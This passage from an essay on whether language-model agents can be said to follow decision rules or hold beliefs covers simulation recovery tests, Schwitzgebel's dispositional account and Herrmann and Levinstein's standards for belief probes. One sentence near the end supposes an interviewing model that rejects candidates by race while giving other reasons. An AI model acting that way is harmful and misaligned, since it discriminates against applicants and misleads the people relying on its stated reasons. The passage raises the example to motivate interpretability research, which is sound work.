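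In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) simulated five rules and measured how well four learning methods predicted 1,500 new choices. One rule was a weighted sum of attributes. Another, the lexicographic semiorder, decides by the most important attribute on which the options differ noticeably. No method was best for every rule. With 300 training choices, a neural network predicted the lexicographic agents best. With four attributes and 100 or fewer training choices, the best method was a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve to each attribute and adds up the results.

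The lexicographic agents do not add anything up, so the form of the best predictor can be a poor guide to the agent's rule, especially when data are scarce. The exact rankings are less certain because, in the published formula for most of the simulated rules, the setting meant to control randomness multiplies the odds of choosing the left-hand option. The simulated agents may therefore have been biased towards that side.

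A recovery test covers only the rules that the researcher simulates. If these are expected utility and prospect theory, the test cannot reveal that the real agent is basing its choices on an identifier in the prompt. It helps to also simulate some agents that follow neither theory, such as one that always picks option A, and see which theory the analysis assigns to them.

### What does it take to attribute a rule?

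Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's choices could ever be enough to show what it believes, even if the agent has passed all these tests. The same disagreement applies to whether its choices could show which decision rule it uses.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues that to have a belief is to have a stable pattern of dispositions, whatever internal mechanism produces it. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Someone who tends to act and react as extraverts do is an extravert, regardless of what kind of brain they have. He also argues that people who ask about beliefs want to know about these dispositions, because they care about what someone will do, feel and infer.

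Schwitzgebel's own account of belief includes conscious experience among the dispositions. He leaves open whether language models have such experience and proposes the term "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour and the right links between behaviours. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked and relies on it when answering other questions. By the same standard, an agent follows expected utility if its choices reliably fit the theory across a wide range of situations.

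One objection to Schwitzgebel's account is that a model might pass every test by repeating memorised answers. He can reply that such a model lacks the disposition, because it would choose differently in cases it has not memorised. The objection therefore counts against narrow tests rather than his account, but it means that attributing a rule on his account takes much more than a good score on one set of gambles.

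Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read and change a model's internal states far more easily than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth and propose four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

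- Accuracy: what researchers read from the representation is mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the representation guides what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein show why accuracy is not enough, using an earlier probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal states. The probe had classified statements from a set of common facts as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had apparently detected something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. A decision rule can likewise coincide with an agent's real rule on ordinary problems.

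A defender of Schwitzgebel could object that people successfully attributed beliefs to each other for thousands of years without looking inside anyone's head. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, and agree that many accounts of belief do not require internal representations, but their argument is about evidence. In 2024 they could say that language models do little except produce text. That is less true now that models shop and trade, so behaviour provides more evidence than it did. But their example of a model that interviews job candidates still applies. Such a model might reject people because of their race while giving other reasons, and its recommendations alone may not show this.

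The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Schwitzgebel says what it is to have a belief, while Herrmann and Levinstein mainly say how to find out whether a language model has one. For a seller who wants to know how an agent will respond to a new price, a stable disposition is enough. To show that the agent computes expected value, a researcher would have to find an internal signal that tracks probability times payoff across wordings and subjects, then change the signal and see whether the choice changes as the formula predicts. Removing an attribute from the prompt, as Freedman and Toni did, shows that the choice depends on that attribute but not how the model combines it with the others. Sun and colleagues think internal experiments are probably necessary to identify the processes behind the choices they observed, but they have not yet run any.
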